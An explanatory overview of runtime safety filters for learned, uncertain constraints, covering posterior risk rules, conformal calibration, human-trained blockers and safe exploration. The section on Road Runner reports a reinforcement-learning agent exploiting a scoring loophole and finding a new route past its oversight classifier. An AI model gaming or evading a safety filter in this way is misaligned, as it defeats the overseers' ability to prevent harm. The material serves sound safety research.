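# Runtime safety filters that act on uncertain learned constraints

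## How a filter judges actions when the constraint is learned

A runtime safety filter is software that checks each action a controller proposes and passes, blocks or replaces it before the machine acts. Most work on such filters comes from robotics. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) takes its examples from robot vacuum cleaners, motorway driving and walking robots. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of check as a guardrail for AI systems in general.

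In the textbook case, an engineer writes down what counts as unsafe, such as leaving the track or exceeding a set speed, but often nobody can do this. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) mentions a surgical robot that must handle soft tissue gently and a drone flying near people who tolerate different speeds. A filter for such a machine has to learn its constraint from demonstrations by a careful person, the moments when an observer pressed stop, or records of what went wrong. Finite data usually fit more than one constraint, so the filter will meet actions that one plausible constraint forbids and another allows.

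### The filter loop

Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, and a policy picks an action a. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the system then moves to state s′, regardless of earlier states and actions. The environment also returns a reward r. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The task policy is the policy that pursues the reward.

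*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor, a backup policy and an intervention scheme. The monitor tests whether a proposed action preserves safety. The backup policy, which may be as simple as braking, can keep the system safe on its own. The intervention scheme determines what the machine executes when a proposal fails the test. In each cycle, the task policy reads the state and proposes an action, the monitor tests it, the machine executes either the proposal or a substitute, and the world moves to its next state.

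The "something else" varies. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the options into masking, replacement and projection:

- Masking removes doubtful actions from the menu before the task policy chooses.
- Replacement lets the task policy choose freely and then substitutes another action for a doubtful one. The substitute can be a random action from the accepted set or the output of a backup policy. When there is no time to work out the whole accepted set, only the backup policy is practical.
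- Projection moves the proposal to the nearest accepted action, that is, the accepted action â with the smallest distance to a.

Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but not for "open the valve" and "sound the horn". Where a distance exists, projection tends to give smoother motion. Wang and colleagues note that a filter that switches abruptly to its backup can make a machine chatter back and forth when the task policy keeps driving the machine towards the boundary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both masking and correction for shields, which are filters computed from a finite model of the environment and a formal safety property.

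### The failure set and the safe set

The failure set contains the states that are themselves violations, such as collisions. A filter that only keeps the next state out of this set will often act too late. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to turn away has not collided yet, but no action can prevent the collision. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car that is heading for a cliff and has to slow down long before anything abnormal happens.

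A filter therefore works with a safe set. A safe set does not overlap the failure set, and from every state in it some policy can keep the system inside it forever. Control theorists call a set with this second property controlled-invariant. Everything outside the largest safe set, called the maximal safe set, forms the backward reachable tube, which consists of the failure set and the states from which failure is unavoidable.

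One way to compute the maximal safe set starts from a function l(x), the distance from state x to the failure set, which turns negative inside it. For each possible sequence of controls, take the smallest value of l along the path that follows. The safety value V(x) is the best such minimum that any sequence of controls can achieve:

V(x) = sup over controls of (min over time of l)

V is zero or positive exactly on the maximal safe set, so a monitor can check whether a state is in that set from the sign of V. Control barrier filters use a related function and limit how fast it can decrease.

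Hsu and colleagues show that if the maximal safe set is known, a perfect filter exists, which overrides only those actions that would immediately take the system out of the set. A smaller safe set is easy to find but may be useless, as with a robot that stays safe by never moving. Prototype self-driving cars similarly used to give up on merging into moderately busy traffic and take the off-ramp.

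When the constraint is learned, the filter has several candidate constraints, and the true one is unknown. Each candidate c has its own failure set and hence its own safe set, written S_c below.

### What exactly is uncertain

Uncertainty about the constraint is easily confused with uncertainty about the dynamics or perception. The dynamics may be uncertain because wind, motor wear or an inexact model can make the machine's motion differ from the prediction. Perception may also be uncertain, since sensors are noisy and objects hide one another. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) represents these with separate noise terms, one in the equation for the next state and one in the equation for the measurement. The constraint is a separate function, g(x, u) ≤ 0, which may be partly or wholly unknown. Even when a robot's current and next positions are known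 exactly, its filter can lack the information to determine whether the next position is allowed.

Wind gusts create aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcomes themselves. An unknown but fixed constraint creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) notes that treating epistemic uncertainty with probabilities requires a prior distribution over the unknown quantity. Without a prior, one can still list the possibilities and guard against all of them.

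Bayes' rule combines a prior with the data D to give a constraint posterior p(c | D), which assigns a probability to each candidate constraint c. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) compute this posterior by discarding every constraint under which the observed demonstrations would not have been locally optimal, then dividing the probability among the rest in proportion to the prior.

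### The decision rule, worked through in a corridor

The basic rule adds up the posterior probability of the constraints that the action would break. For a proposed action a in state s,

risk(s, a) = Σ p(c | D) · P(s′ is not in S_c | s, a),

where the sum runs over all candidate constraints. The filter refuses the action if the risk exceeds a chosen limit δ.

Suppose a robot in a corridor moves exactly as commanded, can stop at once, and must not pass an edge somewhere ahead. Based on the data, the edge is at 6 metres with probability 0.1, at 7 metres with probability 0.3, or at 8 metres with probability 0.6. Moving to 6.5 metres breaks the constraint only if the edge is at 6 metres, so the risk is 0.1. The filter blocks the move if the risk limit δ is 0.05 and allows it if δ is 0.2.

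Two simpler filters are useful for comparison. One computes the posterior mean of the edge's position, 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.5 metres, and treats it as the true position. The other assumes the worst case and stops the robot at 6 metres.

| Destination | Risk | Rule, δ = 0.05 | Rule, δ = 0.2 | Mean filter | Worst-case filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m | 0 | passes | passes | passes | passes |
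| 6.5 m | 0.1 | refuses | passes | passes | refuses |
| 7.5 m | 0.4 | refuses | refuses | passes | refuses |
| 7.9 m | 0.4 | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The mean filter performs poorly in this example because it allows the robot to go to 7.5 metres, where the risk is 40 per cent, but refuses 7.9 metres, where the risk is the same. The average of the possible edges may not be a possible edge itself, and it doesn't correspond to any set level of risk.

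A common repair is to use a pessimistic bound, such as the mean minus two standard deviations. The standard deviation here is about 0.67 metres, which puts the limit at about 6.16 metres. This limit is less cautious than it looks, because the risk is already 0.1 anywhere past 6 metres. Two standard deviations would leave a tail of about 2 per cent if the posterior were a bell curve, but this one consists of three lumps.

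The worst-case filter never accepts a violation as long as the true edge is among the candidates, but in more complex settings it may leave the robot with no action it can take. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where there are many constraints. Unless the demonstrations came up against every one of them, no path is certain to be safe, so a planner that must satisfy all possible constraints finds no plan.

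A rule from Bengio and colleagues lies between these. The filter ranks the candidates from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. It then refuses an action if any remaining candidate puts the action's risk above the limit. In the corridor, the filter keeps the edge at 7 metres when α is at most 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the edge at 6 metres when α is at most 0.1. The robot can therefore go to 8 metres when α = 0.5, to 7 when α = 0.2 and to 6 when α = 0.05.

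The rule is appealing because of a theorem that holds even when the data are not independent draws. If α is below the chosen failure probability multiplied by the prior probability of the true candidate, the true candidate stays in the set at every step, except with that failure probability. The drawback is that α may have to be very small. In the corridor example, if the true edge is at 6 metres, with prior probability 0.1, and the accepted failure probability is 0.05, α must be below 0.005, which is so low that almost every candidate stays in the set.

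Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps, in which too high a reward set off an explosion and ended the episode. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting. With α near 0, the filter rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as the basic posterior rule, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. These results suggest that the cautious rule's main advantage is its theorem rather than better performance, though one small game is not conclusive.

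The safe set matters again once the robot is moving. Suppose the corridor robot is at 5.5 metres, moving at 2 metres per second, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop, so it will come to rest at 6.5 metres. If the edge is at 6 metres, the robot has already left the safe set, although it is still half a metre from the edge. The risk in this state is therefore 0.1, but a filter that checked only the failure set would calculate it as zero.

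In more complex environments, a state may lie in the safe set of every candidate constraint even though no single manoeuvre from it is safe under all of them, for example when the robot should swerve left under one candidate and right under another. The risk formula above then underestimates the risk, and the filter should instead compute the risk of the backup policy it would use.

### Why constraint risk persists

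Suppose the robot moves to 6.5 metres and stays there for 20 steps. Seen from the start, the risk of a violation is 0.1 at each step and also 0.1 over all 20 steps, because if the edge is at 6, every step is a violation, and otherwise none are.

Independent risks, by contrast, accumulate with each step. If a fresh gust of wind had a 0.1 chance of causing a violation at each step, the chance of at least one violation in 20 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Bengio and colleagues do the same calculation for their 25-step game and get 0.93. The noise in each reward was independent in their game, which explains why, at a limit of 0.1, many episodes ended in an explosion even when the filter had access to the true theory.

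For a fixed constraint, the right quantity is the probability that the whole plan is safe, which Chou and colleagues calculate as the total posterior probability of the constraints that the plan satisfies from beginning to end. In the corridor, this depends only on the furthest point the robot reaches. Boole's bound, a standard shortcut that adds up the risks of the separate steps, would give 20 × 0.1 = 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) derives tighter bounds for collision risk that do not assume independent steps, and finds Boole's bound conservative there too.

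Errors in the dynamics can also persist when an unknown quantity stays fixed. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) gives the example of a payload whose mass is unknown but constant for a whole episode. An error in the estimated mass biases the prediction at every step in the same direction, and a guarantee for the whole trajectory must account for this.

Limiting the risk of each step does not limit the risk of the whole episode. If δ is 0.35, the filter refuses a direct move to 7.5 metres, which carries a risk of 0.4, but allows a move to 6.5, which carries a risk of 0.1. If the robot reaches 6.5 safely, the edge cannot be at 6, and the risk of going on to 7.5 falls to 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, so the filter allows that move too. The two moves together carry the same 0.4 risk as the direct move, measured from the start. A designer who wants to limit the risk of the episode has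 to keep track of the risk already taken.

### What a refusal keeps out of the data

If the robot stands at 6.5 metres and a sensor or an observer confirms that there is no violation, the edge cannot be at 6. The posterior probability becomes one third for an edge at 7 metres and two thirds for one at 8. The worst-case filter then moves its limit from 6 to 7 metres, and the mean filter moves its limit from 7.5 to about 7.67. Chou and colleagues update their posterior in this way during execution, removing every constraint that contradicts a state observed to be safe or unsafe.

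A filter with δ = 0.05 forbids the visit. The robot stays at or before 6 metres, where all three candidates predict the same observations, so the posterior never changes. The filter therefore keeps refusing 6.5 metres indefinitely, although the odds are nine to one that the place is safe. On average it gives up 1.5 metres of usable corridor. Refusing a safe action is called a false refusal. A filter that makes many false refusals is conservative, and one that makes few is permissive. The opposite error, accepting an unsafe action, is called a missed hazard.

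Running the filter for longer does not fix the problem. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on the truth when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the candidates make different predictions about them. A filter violates the first condition because its decisions determine which states the machine visits. In the corridor, it also violates the second. Under weaker assumptions, they can show only that the truth is unlikely to lose most of its prior probability. They list excessive caution as an open problem, since simple theories that classify harmless actions as harmful can remain plausible however much data is collected. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. In the corridor, one person walking to 6.5 metres and back would be enough.

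### Conformal calibration

Every number so far depends on the prior. If the edge is at 5 metres but the prior gave that no probability, every filter in the table, including the worst-case filter, will let the robot pass it. Conformal calibration sets a filter's threshold without a prior, by counting errors on held-out examples.

The recipe, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, lay it out, starts with a filter that gives each proposed action a hazard score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. The engineer sets aside n actions that are known hazards and that played no part in training the score. For a tolerated miss rate δ, calculate

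k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋,

that is, δ(n + 1) rounded down, and set τ to the k-th smallest of the n scores. With 19 hazards and δ = 0.1, k is 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest score.

The proof is by counting. If a new hazard is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The filter misses the hazard only if its score takes one of the k places below τ. The probability of that is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than δ.

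Since k must be at least 1, a miss rate of 5 per cent needs at least 19 hazards and a rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99. Feldman and colleagues count ranks from the opposite end, because their score is the distance to the nearest state at which a person pressed stop, so a low score is suspicious. Their threshold has rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the miss rate. The smallest miss rate they can guarantee from N stops is 1/(N + 1), or about 4 per cent from 25 stops.

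Here, "of the same sort" means exchangeable. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) explains that examples are exchangeable if, when the calibration examples and the new one are shuffled together, every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. It may not hold when a filter is calibrated on one task policy's hazards and then attached to another policy, since the new policy can become unsafe in new ways. Feldman and colleagues therefore advise collecting data from starting conditions that match those of deployment.

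A conformal miss rate of 0.05 means that, if an action is unsafe, the filter has at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting it. This is easily mistaken for a posterior risk of 0.05, which means that a particular action, given the data, has a 5 per cent chance of being unsafe. The share of accepted actions that are unsafe also depends on how common hazards are. If a filter misses 5 per cent of hazards and passes 90 per cent of safe actions, about 0.06 per cent of the actions it accepts are unsafe when 1 in 100 proposals is a hazard, and about 5 per cent when half are.

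The probability is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. The true miss rate for any one set may be higher or lower, and Feldman and colleagues note that it follows a Beta distribution when calibration uses held-out data. With 19 hazards and δ = 0.1, the miss rate averages 10 per cent, but about 1 calibration set in 12 produces a filter that misses more than 20 per cent. An engineer with only one calibration set therefore has reason to collect more hazards than the formula requires.

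The guarantee also depends on what counts as one "example". *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on the short run of actions that led to each recorded spill, so its guarantee is about whether the filter accepts such a run. Mootz and colleagues bound the chance that a system leaves its recoverable states in one step, provided the backup policy works. Feldman and colleagues use only the first unsafe state of each trial, so their miss rate applies to whole trials.

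Misses can also cluster. Luo and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds for each new example separately, but one miss may make the next more likely. This matters little to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but it matters to the operator of a large fleet, because many cars could fail together. Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between failures in two sets of real driving data. However, a filter that has learned an edge in the wrong place would repeat its mistake on every visit there.

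Conformal calibration bounds the rate of missed hazards but not the rate of false refusals. A filter with a worthless score can still satisfy the guarantee by refusing nearly every action, including safe ones. A good score is therefore still needed to limit false refusals, and the posterior risk from the corridor can serve as one. A bad prior then leads to more false refusals, but the bound on missed hazards holds as long as new hazards resemble the old ones.

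## Filters trained on human stop signals

A person who cannot define "unsafe" can often still recognise unsafe behaviour and press stop. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used such interruptions to build a filter for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. They wanted the agent to learn without ever taking a catastrophic action, even at the start of training. They defined an action as catastrophic if the human overseer would not accept it under any circumstances. For example, a self-driving car may go too slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian.

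### A classifier that imitates a person's blocks

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every step of an Atari game, seeing both the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty instead of the reward. The computer stored each state and action, along with whether the person blocked it. After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, to predict the person's blocks. This classifier, called the Blocker, then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at the game's normal speed.

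The network gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the Blocker refuses any action that scores above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low because they wanted almost no missed hazards, even if that meant more false refusals. They start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent can learn the game.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the experiments used stand-ins. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A single move at the last moment can avert any of these, so a filter that looks one action ahead is enough, and the overseer needs no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

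The substitute actions were simple too. In Pong the Blocker always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again, and the Blocker never rejected the action with the lowest score, so at least one action always remained.

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

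Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. They traced the problem in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. When they switched learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes. A filter of this kind therefore has to stay in place as long as the agent keeps learning, even if the agent seems safe.

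### How the agent got past the filter in Road Runner

The Road Runner result came from a second attempt, after the first Blocker failed because of a loophole in the game's scoring. An agent that dies at the right moment on the first level gets to repeat part of it, and it can earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. The agent therefore gains from dying on the first level, which the Blocker is meant to prevent.

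For the first 16 million frames the death rate stayed low, apart from a few spikes. Then it climbed almost to the rate of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the Blocker still stopped the usual version of the trick, but the agent had found a new one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the classifier misjudged it.

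Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 in the training data and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Human labeling errors had evidently contributed to the failure, though the experiment does not show how much of it was due to them and how much to a lack of examples.

A filter's error rate on test data is a poor guide to how often it will fail when an agent is rewarded for getting past it. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous action in 1,000. An agent that tries dangerous actions at random will get past it about once in 1,000 attempts. But if dying earns points, the agent is penalized for each blocked attempt and rewarded for the one that gets through, so it learns to repeat the missed action more and more often. Eventually that action may account for most of the dangerous actions the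 agent tries, even though the classifier has not changed.

The earlier spikes in the death rate fit this explanation. They were also failures of the Blocker, but they came with lower reward and did not last. The Pong results fit it too. The Pong Blocker worked on several agents it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. But this was a much easier test than Road Runner, because the zone is a very simple concept and ordinary Pong gives no points for entering it.

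### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or a little over 4 hours.

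This took little time only because the untrained agent kept trying to do the forbidden thing. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to about 100,000. With such a careful agent from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days. Rare hazards take longer to label, and a better-behaved agent makes them rarer. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

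Blocking can make the examples scarce. In Space Invaders, once the person blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had learned it would not be penalized. It rarely went near the other two, so collecting examples there would have taken an estimated 70 hours. Saunders and colleagues addressed this by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. The robot in the corridor had the same problem, because its filter kept it away from the places where it could have learned more.

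Later work tried to reduce the need for human oversight by giving the agent a model of its environment. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combined the blocking scheme with model-based learning, which needs less experience and so less oversight. In *Look Before You Leap* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained four Blockers. Before each action, their system predicts several steps ahead and averages the four Blockers' scores at each step. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, a planner chooses a different action. The filter can therefore act before a catastrophe becomes unavoidable. On five simulated control tasks, Xu and colleagues report fewer catastrophes than with the 2017 scheme, even though both methods used the same Blocker and the same way of replacing actions.

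### Learning from stopped runs

Feldman and colleagues ask less of the person. The person watches a robot carry out its task, usually in simulation, and stops any run that becomes unsafe. Each stopped run contributes one unsafe state, the one at which the person stopped it. The filter raises an alert when the robot comes within a threshold distance of any of these states, and conformal calibration sets that threshold.

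Suppose an observer has stopped the corridor robot four times, at 6.0, 6.2, 6.6 and 7.4 metres. The distances from each stop to its nearest neighbour are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 metres. For a miss rate of 40 per cent, the rank is (4 + 1) × 0.6 = 3, so the threshold is the third-smallest distance, 0.4 metres. The filter then alerts anywhere within 0.4 metres of a past stop, a zone of 5.6–7.8 metres. For a miss rate of 20 per cent, the rank is 4, the threshold is 0.8 metres, and the alert zone widens to 5.2–8.2 metres.

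Conformal calibration usually needs held-out examples, but this method uses the same stops both to define the alert zone and to set its size. This works because of a symmetry between the next unsafe state and the four old ones. Suppose we pool them and measure the distance from each of the five to its nearest neighbour. Because we treat all five the same way, the new state's distance is equally likely to have any rank, ties aside.

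The engineer doesn't know the new state in advance and has to measure the old distances without it. With an ordinary distance, leaving it out never changes the filter's decision. The new state can shorten an old stop's distance only by becoming that stop's nearest neighbour. Its own distance is then no longer than the shortened one, so it ranks no higher than that stop whether or not the engineer includes it. With other measures of dissimilarity, leaving the new state out can only raise the threshold, so any change makes the filter more cautious.

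The zone can still catch more unsafe states than the target requires, because the formula rounds the rank up and because two stops that are each other's nearest neighbours, like those at 6.0 and 6.2 metres, have the same nearest-neighbour distance. Feldman and colleagues prove that with an ordinary distance and N stops, the average excess is at most 2/(N + 1), or about 8 percentage points with 25 stops.

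Reusing the stops matters because there are so few. For comparison, Feldman and colleagues calibrated other classifiers in the usual way, holding back 10 of 25 stops. The lowest miss rate that 10 stops can guarantee is about 9 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for all 25.

Since the miss rate ε applies to whole runs, it also limits how often the robot fails without warning. If the task policy becomes unsafe in a fraction β of its runs, the probability of an unsafe run without any warning is at most εβ. An engineer can use this bound to choose ε. If the policy fails in 52 per cent of runs and the target is at most 5 per cent of runs failing without warning, ε should be about 0.05/0.52, or 0.096.

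To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues also use states from safe runs and score a new state by its distance to the nearest unsafe state minus its distance to the nearest safe one. The guarantee still holds because the proof works for any measure of dissimilarity.

They tested the warnings on a simulated quadcopter whose planner did not know about some obstacles. A collision ended the run automatically, so these labels did not come from a person. Over 20 repetitions with 25 crashes each, the rate of crashes without warning stayed within the bound. The method raised about as many false alarms as the best standard classifier, a random forest that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe examples, and fewer than the others.

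In a second test, one of the researchers provided the labels by watching 200 simulated drone flights towards a gate and stopping the 45 in which the drone seemed unlikely to get through. The filter compressed the camera images to 400 numbers each and then compared them. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four compression methods, but the number of false alarms varied. Principal component analysis (a simple statistical method) and a variant of it did better on this small data set than two neural networks.

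### From an alert to a backup policy

An alert can make a drone hover or call a person, but Feldman and colleagues also built an automatic backup. Their quadcopter uses model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The filter checks every state in the plan. If one lies in the alert zone, a backup policy steers the drone towards the nearest recorded safe flight that never entered the zone and follows it. The normal planner resumes once the drone is close to the recorded flight and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or after a time limit.

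With 25 recorded crashes and ε = 0.1, the backup reduced the collision rate from 52 to 14 per cent in 50 simulated flights. The bound εβ is about 5 per cent, but it covers only crashes without a warning, and a drone can still crash after the backup has taken over. When Feldman and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 20 times at each of several values of ε, the crash rate was close to εβ.

When the planner was instead made to keep out of the alert zone, 32 per cent of flights still crashed. With a softer penalty for entering the zone, 30 per cent did. The crashes now clustered at the corners of obstacles, where the learned zone failed to cover them. The planner took the shortest way around the zone, and that route often ran through the gaps in its coverage. Something similar happened in Road Runner, although the quadcopter did no learning. Any optimiser that treats a learned boundary as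 exact will tend to push against it where it is wrong. The backup avoids much of this because the original planner doesn't take the zone into account, so until an alert comes, the drone flies just as it did when the data were collected.

Another alternative, a learned safety critic that estimates the risk of each action, left the crash rate at 50 per cent. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the critic gave low risk estimates to actions unlike those in its training data. They add that the critic's designers had trained it on several hundred failures, not 25, and had let it improve through further practice.

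For the hardware test, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights through a room and stopped 52 of them because the drone flew too close to a table or tried to go under it, went through a ladder, or passed too near a gate. With ε = 0.096, the team made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. The drone flew higher over the table, no longer got stuck near the gate and stayed out of the ladder. These flights support the claim that the filter picked up the labeller's preferences, but they can't confirm the 5 per cent target, because that rate would produce only about one or two failures in 30 flights and the original policy flew only in simulation.

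### When the hazards change

Feldman and colleagues bound how much their guarantee weakens when future unsafe states come from a different distribution than the recorded ones. If d is the total variation distance between the two distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap), the guaranteed catch rate falls by at most N/(N + 1) × (2d − d²).

The test used a room with two groups of pillars and varied how often the drone started near each group. If a quarter of the recorded crashes and half of the later ones involve the first group, d is at most 0.25, and with 25 stops the bound allows the miss rate to rise by 42 percentage points. But the miss rate stayed near its target of 5 per cent, because the data contained both kinds of crash. When the data contained no crashes into the first group, the miss rate rose sharply as those crashes became more common, and came fairly close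 to the bound.

An agent that is still learning can cause the same kind of shift. The Road Runner agent's deaths in the top corner were a new kind of failure, so the guarantee from a conformal threshold calibrated on the earlier deaths would not have covered them.

### What a stop signal records

Both filters learn when a person would intervene, which is not always when something is unsafe. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised the training of a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when the robot's progress stalled. A filter trained on such data might learn to block slow but harmless behaviour. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, so it is not always a good substitute.

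Delay in the human's signal is another source of error. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains a failure detector on takeovers by human operators, who react some time after the action that caused the problem. It therefore labels the problem as starting 1.5 seconds before the takeover. The right label for the 3.5 seconds before that is unclear, so it excludes them when training the detector's safe-or-unsafe output. Saunders and colleagues largely avoided the delay by slowing the game down until the person could block each action before it happened.

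Late stops matter more for Feldman and colleagues, because their guarantee counts an alert at the moment of failure as a success. They suggest that the labeller stop a run early, when a collision seems imminent, or that the engineer mark a state several steps before the failure. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) applied the second idea for test pilots in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. They calibrated on states 0.25 seconds before failure in 50 simulated flights and counted any later alert as a miss. The miss rate stayed within the bound. However, the labels came from a fixed limit on sideways acceleration, and a quarter of a second gives a pilot very little time to react.

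People also disagree about what is unsafe. Feldman and colleagues propose building a separate alert zone from each of two people's stops, then checking whether each zone catches the right share of the other person's stops. If both zones pass, the engineer can pool the data. If not, the filter can alert in either zone, which respects both people's limits but will probably cause more false alarms.

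### How much each filter reveals about its own errors

Saunders and colleagues did not calibrate the Blocker's probability-like score or state a miss rate for their filter. Good results on held-out data would not have established the miss rate, because a classifier that misses 2 per cent of catastrophes still has about a 9 per cent chance of catching all of 120 independent ones. The four Blockers of Xu and colleagues could in principle show where the data are thin, because separately trained classifiers tend to disagree there. But the blocking rule uses only their average score, so four scores of 0.25 lead to the same decision as three scores of 0 and one of 1.

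Feldman and colleagues can state a miss rate, averaged over the data sets they might have collected. Their filter also gives each state a p-value, the smallest ε at which it would raise no alert there. A high p-value means the state resembles past stops. A low p-value is harder to interpret, because a filter that uses only the distance to past stops gives low p-values both to states that are clearly safe and to states unlike anything in the data, such as the top corner in Road Runner.

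Feldman and colleagues also tried a version that alerts whenever a state is far from every safe example. It met the same bound on missed hazards, but it raised many false alarms because new flights often started far from any recorded one. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling the person back when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. That would save many hours of watching, but the method for detecting unfamiliar territory would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe that the Blocker cannot.

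## Filters that learn an unknown constraint through cautious trials

A filter trained on stop signals learns only from situations that a person has watched. If the machine can measure how close it is to a violation, the filter can run its own tests. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents such a filter, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). It wraps around a task policy, which can be any algorithm that proposes decisions without regard to safety, such as one that tunes a controller or plans a rover's route. When the safety of a proposal is uncertain, GoOSE first tries other actions already classified as safe and uses the measurements to determine whether the proposal is safe.

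A point x is safe if q(x) is zero or more. For a rover, q could be the steepest slope it can climb minus the slope at x. The function q is unknown, but each visit to a point gives a noisy measurement of it. Slopes usually get steeper gradually, so measurements on safe ground carry some information about the ground beyond. The corridor filter had no such information because everything before the edge looked the same, so it never learned what it forbade.

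### A Gaussian process as a model of the constraint

GoOSE models q as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the values at two points go together. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the points and ℓ is a length scale. After measurements y at several points, the estimate at a new point x has mean and variance

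μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

In this formula, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and the measured points, K is the matrix of kernel values between pairs of measured points, I is the identity matrix, and s² is the noise variance. σ is small near the measured points and returns to its starting value far from them. The filter uses μ − βσ as its pessimistic bound and μ + βσ as its optimistic bound.

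Suppose β is 2. Action A has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so its lower bound is 0.1 and it passes. Action B has mean 0.3 and the same standard deviation, so its range is −0.1 to 0.7. The filter refuses B for now, but B may well be safe and is worth learning about. An action with mean −0.5 and the same standard deviation would have an upper bound of −0.1, and the filter would reject it.

Trying A can give the filter enough information to allow B. If the errors in the two estimates have correlation ρ and the measurement at A is exact, a reading y changes B's mean to 0.3 + ρ(y − 0.5) and its standard deviation to 0.2√(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.9 and a reading of 0.6, B's mean becomes 0.39, its standard deviation 0.087 and its lower bound about 0.22, so the filter allows B. With ρ = 0.4, the same reading gives a lower bound of about −0.03, and the filter still refuses B.

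Measuring A again would not help, since its value is already known exactly. In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) define a point's irreducible uncertainty as the variance that would remain there even with perfect knowledge of the whole area open to sampling. Outside that area, it is usually above zero. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, choosing each test to reduce uncertainty about the target brings that uncertainty down towards the irreducible level. The filter may therefore remain unsure whether an action is safe until it can test closer to that action.

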